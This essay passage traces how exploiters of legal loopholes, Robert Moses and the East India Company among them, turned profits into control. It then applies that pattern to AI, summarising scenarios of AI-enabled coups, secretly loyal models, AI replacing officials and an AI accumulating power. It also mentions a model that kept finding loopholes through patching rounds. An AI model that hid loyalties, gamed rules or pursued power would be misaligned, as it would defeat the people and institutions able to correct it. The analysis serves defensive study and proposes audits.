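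Narrow powers seem safer than broad ones. An official who pauses a payment for a few days can prevent most of the damage, and an honest claimant loses little by waiting. Wrongly cancelling completed trades does more harm, so the case for written reasons, quick independent review and compensation is stronger. The nickel traders whose trades were cancelled did get a review, but it took two and a half years, and the exchange was largely immune from damages.

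### Whether repair can keep pace

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a language model kept finding loopholes through a hundred rounds of patching, although the most valuable ones came early. By contrast, the second major scheme JPMorgan's traders used in California seems to have earned more than the first. Patching after every round may therefore leave exploiters with little to gain in some institutions and an equally good alternative in others. The outcome probably depends on whether officials remove the source of the money, such as an overgenerous guarantee, or only one way of reaching it.

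An institution doesn't have to find every loophole to keep its losses steady. On average:

weekly loss = new exploits per week × weeks each one lasts × weekly take from each

Suppose exploiters find six loopholes a year, and each stays open for 26 weeks and costs the institution $1 million a week. On average, three are open at a time, so the institution loses $3 million a week. If AI raises the number found to 24 a year, officials have to close each one within six and a half weeks to keep the loss the same. They could take longer if they reduced the loss from each loophole, for example by capping payments.

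Electricity markets would be a good place to measure whether rule changes keep up with exploitation, because operators keep every bid and FERC publishes the rule changes. A researcher could list every bidding scheme that led to a rule change since 2005, with the date it began, the date the operator noticed it, the date the change took effect and how much money the scheme took. Operators would be keeping up if total losses stayed flat or fell as traders adopted AI, even if the number of schemes rose. They would be falling behind if each rule change took as long as before while new schemes appeared sooner and earned as much. The list would miss schemes that nobody noticed, so the researcher would also need to check a random sample of old bids.

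## Whether gains turn into lasting power

California's grid operator lost tens of millions of dollars to JPMorgan's bids, but it could still change its rules, and regulators could still fine the bank. An exploiter takes control of an institution only when it can block such corrections or decide how the institution uses its money and authority. The scheme can then continue with no obvious time limit. A country can survive large losses to tax schemes every year. Only a loss of control is directly relevant to the fear that AI systems, or a few people using them, could end up governing everyone else.

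### Robert Moses and the Triborough bonds

Robert Moses never won an election, but he directed much of the building of New York's parks, bridges and highways between 1924 and 1968, at times holding 12 public posts at once. He was reputed to be the best bill drafter in Albany, the state capital. The 1924 law that created his first agency, a parks commission for Long Island, let it acquire land by "entry and appropriation". Legislators tended to read "appropriation" as a grant of money, but the phrase referred to an older statute that let an official take land by walking onto it and telling the owner that it now belonged to the state.

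Moses's most valuable clause concerned the Triborough Bridge. In 1933 the state created an authority, a public corporation that sells bonds and repays them from tolls, to build the bridge. According to NYC Municipal Archives' *Triborough Bridge*, the bridge was supposed to be "self-liquidating", so the tolls would stop once they had covered its cost. Moses joined the authority in 1934 and soon ran it. The bridge opened in 1936 and carried 11.2 million cars in its first year. At that rate the authority would pay off its debts early and cease to exist.

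A few years later, an amendment let the authority replace its old bonds with new ones whenever it liked. The routine-sounding wording survives in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 561*, which allows bonds "partly to refund bonds then outstanding and partly for any other corporate purpose". Suppose the authority owes $30 million and has $5 million a year left over from tolls. Ignoring interest, it would repay its debt and close in six years. If it instead borrows $60 million for 40 years, repays the old bonds and spends the rest on another bridge, it can stay open for 40 more years and have more tolls to borrow against.

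The bonds also protected Moses from a legislature that might change its mind. In Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*, the state promises bondholders not to limit the authority's power to run its crossings and set tolls until it has repaid them. It also promises that nobody will build a competing road crossing of the East River north of 73rd Street. The US Constitution restricts states from passing laws that impair contracts, so the state risked losing in court if it repealed such a promise. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's repeal of a similar promise to another authority's bondholders. Moses could turn a statute that the next legislature could otherwise repeal into a contract, and renew it with each bond issue.

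Robert Caro (1974) reports in his biography *The Power Broker* that Triborough spent about $1 million a year on legal fees, insurance commissions and public relations, which Moses distributed among politicians according to their influence. Banks, unions and contractors also profited from his projects. Courts treated an authority's records like those of a private company, so reporters could not see who received what. Caro considers Moses personally honest about money, but these legal benefits served the same purpose as bribes.

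His position had a weakness, though, because the contracts protected the bondholders, and only they or their trustee could enforce them. In 1962 Moses offered to resign from several state posts, a threat that had worked on earlier politicians, and Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted. Rockefeller then arranged to merge Triborough into a new transport agency. The bondholders' trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, which the governor's brother David ran, sued to stop the merger but settled. In March 1968 Moses lost control of Triborough, more than 30 years after he had gained it. The authority still exists, but its board now consists of the members of the larger agency, according to the New York State Senate's *Triborough bridge and tunnel authority*. The state kept using such authorities after Moses, and Eleanor Randolph's *Robert Moses, Builder, Left Behind His Power Tool* put their number in New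 York at about 640.

### Was Moses really in control?

Caro wrote that for 40 years "nothing could stand in Moses' way". Moses replied in a furious statement, transcribed in Boeing's *We Live in a Motorized Civilization* (2021), that officials had approved everything he built. He said that in New York City the Board of Estimate, which included the mayor and other elected officials, was among those that had approved his projects.

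Some later writers have sided with Moses on this point. City Journal's *Robert Moses Reconsidered* traces many of his roads to a plan that prominent New Yorkers published in 1929, before he had much influence in the city. It argues that he lasted because he delivered what politicians, businesses and newspapers wanted. When they stopped wanting expressways across Manhattan, he couldn't build them. Architect Magazine's *An Indecisive Democracy* describes three exhibitions and a book, *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, that recast him as a "can-do bureaucrat". The historian Kenneth Jackson, who co-edited the book, argued that Moses was largely doing what other American cities did in the same decades. Moses lost some fights even at his peak. In 1939 the federal government refused him permission to build a bridge from Manhattan to Brooklyn, so the city got a tunnel.

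The critics are persuasive about the roads, but their case is weaker against Caro's account of how Moses kept his job. Mayors and governors who wanted highways could have had them built by someone they could dismiss. Moses securely controlled an agency and its income, and he had strong but limited influence over the elected officials around him. That is much less than control of a state, but it is about as far as anyone in the documented cases got with legal drafting and money alone.

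### The East India Company

The English East India Company also began with a favourable rule, but it acquired an army. In 1717 the Mughal emperor, who ruled much of India at least in name, let the Company trade in Bengal free of customs duties for 3,000 rupees a year. The concession covered the Company's own goods, but its employees also used the customs passes for their private trade and sold them to local merchants, which cost Bengal's ruler, the nawab, a good deal of revenue.

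In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated the nawab at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, and most of the nawab's army stood aside. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

One of his successors, Mir Qasim, tried to stop the abuse of the passes in 1763. He couldn't make the Company's traders pay duties, so he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed the traders' advantage over local merchants. The Company's officials in Calcutta objected, the dispute became a war, and the Company won.

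In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Robert Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory, which it then taxed. By 1803 it had nearly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

After that, only the British Parliament was in a position to correct anything:

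| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million; created a governor-general, a council and a court in Calcutta | Revenue, army and trade |
| 1784 | Put a board of ministers over its political and military decisions | Trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of British trade with India | The China monopoly and the government of its territories |
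| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether | The government of its territories |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown | Almost nothing |

Parliament held inquiries into the Company in the 1760s and 1770s, and the public knew that employees were coming home rich. But Parliament had a financial reason not to intervene, because from 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. The Massachusetts lottery was slow to act for a similar reason, since it earned money on every ticket the syndicates bought. Famine killed millions in Bengal around 1770 while the Company went on collecting taxes. Parliament intervened in 1773, after the Company ran short of cash. The Company's rule ended only after many of its soldiers rebelled in 1857, 92 years after it gained the right to Bengal's revenue.

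Parliament could reconsider the Company's privileges whenever its charter expired, usually every 20 years, and it took some of them back at the renewals of 1813 and 1833. Triborough also had an expiry date, but New York's legislature gave up the same opportunity through the clause on new bonds, which let Moses postpone that date.

The events of 1858 hardly corrected the East India Company's gains, because Britain took over the Company's powers and kept them until 1947. The nawabs, whose customs rules the Company had first exploited, never recovered their own powers.

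### From gain to control

These two cases and the earlier ones suggest four steps, each of which makes a correction harder.

| Step | How it hinders correction | Who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for lawyers and new schemes | Lottery syndicates, dividend-tax traders, JPMorgan |
| Allies | Gives other people a reason to resist reform | Medicare Advantage insurers |
| Legal protection | Makes reform slow or unlawful | Moses |
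| Force | Stops officials from imposing reform | The East India Company |

The order isn't fixed. The conquistadors started with force, and the Company had soldiers before it had Bengal's taxes.

Most exploiters stopped at money, probably because money was all they wanted. The lottery syndicates didn't want to run a lottery, and JPMorgan's traders didn't want responsibility for the power supply. Going further is also difficult. Each new ally wants a share and might talk or defect. A firm that tries to protect its gains by law has to do so partly in public, where rivals and voters can object. Above all, an exploiter inside a functioning state faces courts and police it doesn't control, which the East India Company did not face in Bengal.

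An AI system might keep going after a trader would stop. If more resources always helped with its goal, it would have a reason to take the next step toward power whenever the risk and effort seemed low enough. The same is true of an ambitious person using an AI system, who could also need fewer allies with its help.

### Coups without accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Most mature democracies have avoided military coups because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. The report describes three ways AI could remove this protection.

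A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader, and this needn't look like a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which takes priority. This omission matters once the head of state gives an illegal order.

**Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build successors that secretly serve that person. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, and some of those systems might eventually run government offices or weapons. Forethought judged in 2025 that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because too many people would be involved. Fewer people would be involved if AI systems did the work.

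A few executives or officials could keep the best AI systems for themselves. They would then have better advice than their opponents on strategy, persuasion and gaps in constitutional law.

A coup is harder to carry out when it needs many people's cooperation. In a hypothetical coup that needs 20 officials, each with an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 1%. If AI systems that always comply replace 15 of the officials, the chance rises to 33%. Real officials' decisions aren't independent, because they watch one another. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already succeeded, and an AI adviser that the whole army consulted could spread that impression in minutes.

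In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. This kind of check would disappear if AI replaced the staff, because AI staff would threaten to leave only if someone had trained them to. The check doesn't always uphold the rules, though, since OpenAI's staff overrode a board that had formal power over Altman.

Most of Forethought's routes assume AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025, and several assume robot soldiers. The most relevant route for a modestly superhuman strategist is the slow one, in which an elected leader dismantles checks on power by mostly legal means. Moses's clauses were an early, city-scale version of this. A leader with exclusive access to an AI that drafts laws better than Moses did could try the same with election law or emergency powers.

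Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers. It also recommends sharing strategic abilities widely, so that a legislature's lawyers have as good an adviser as the president's lawyers have. Forethought concedes that the people best placed to seize power could remove some of these safeguards, but hopes that many of them would take power only if the opportunity came without their seeking it.

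### Dependence, rivals and restraint

AI systems may not turn their gains into lasting power, because they depend on people. They need people to supply chips, electricity and repairs, and the law doesn't let them own property or hold office. A court can freeze the bank account of the company that runs them. Moses's fall suggests that the law protects power only as far as people will enforce it, and a modestly superhuman system would rely on many such people.

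But the Company also depended on people, and it hired them. Indian soldiers conquered much of India for it, and Indian taxes paid their wages. Such dependence protects an institution when the people can see what they are helping with and can refuse together, but it does little when each of them does an ordinary job for ordinary pay.

Rival AI systems might also keep one another in check. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to seize a country if everyone had access to similar abilities. It worries that one project will pull far ahead, or that systems from several suppliers will share a hidden flaw. Rivals could also make a deal that harms everyone else, as the drug companies did when they paid generic makers to delay their products.

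Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an unbeatable AI system with no concern for people might hold back. It can seize everything people have now, worth S, after which they produce little and it collects only s a year. Or it can tax them moderately and collect T every year. Let δ be the value it puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar today. It prefers to tax if:

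δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI system taxes rather than steals as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI system to be patient, since it needn't die. If people can move to a rival AI system's territory, the risk of losing them restrains it in much the same way. Even people who deal with an AI system only once could refuse to produce a surplus until it paid in advance, because it can't steal what they haven't made yet. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI system that cares little about the future and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

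The result holds only if T is larger than s, meaning people are worth more to the system as taxpayers than their property is without them. If machines could use the seized land and factories to produce 50 a year, then s would be 50, and seizing everything would be better at any level of patience. Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, because the AI system's time would be better spent elsewhere. That's true, but the work might not pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their numbers collapsed because the work no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

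Bengal gives the model mixed support. The Company expected to tax the province for decades, so it had good reason to keep its taxpayers alive, yet it kept collecting through a famine. Its employees planned to stay a few years and go home rich, and this principal-agent problem made the Company act less patiently than its shareholders' interests required. In 1793 it did fix the land tax permanently to encourage landowners to invest, which is the kind of self-restraint Thompson predicts, but it did not fix peasants' rents. Even a ruler that taxes people carefully for its own benefit has taken control. Thompson's argument is about whether people would survive losing power, and it gives no reason to think they would keep it.

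The starting case in Thompson's paper, in which governments can still punish theft, is the most relevant to a modestly superhuman system. Governments will punish theft only if doing so costs less than letting it go. An agency won't spend $20,000 to pursue a $5,000 loss, and an exploiter who knows this can take $5,000 many times over. The threat of sanctions is therefore less effective against slow accumulation than against a dramatic seizure of power.

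### Evidence that would decide

Historians could test how often money leads to control by listing every exploiter that has taken more than, say, $100 million from a public institution since 1900 and following each for 30 years. They would record what position each started from and whether it gained a lasting power to block reform. If almost none gained that power, and the exceptions all held public office or commanded soldiers from the start, an AI system that was merely good at making money would be less alarming. If exploiters often gained control wherever courts were weak or officials shared in the profits, the danger would depend more on the institution than on the exploiter's starting position.

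Experiments could test the disagreement about hidden loyalties. One team could train secret loyalties into some copies of a model and leave others unchanged. Independent auditors, with the access that AI companies normally grant, would then try to tell them apart. Forethought proposes a similar exercise inside AI companies. If the auditors reliably found the altered copies, even when the other team had better AI tools, that would remove much of the case for the most alarming route Forethought describes. Governments could also count how many people in each important agency would have to cooperate for an unlawful order to be carried out, and repeat the count as AI systems took over more of the work. If the number fell towards one, the agency's good record and well-drafted rules would offer little reassurance.
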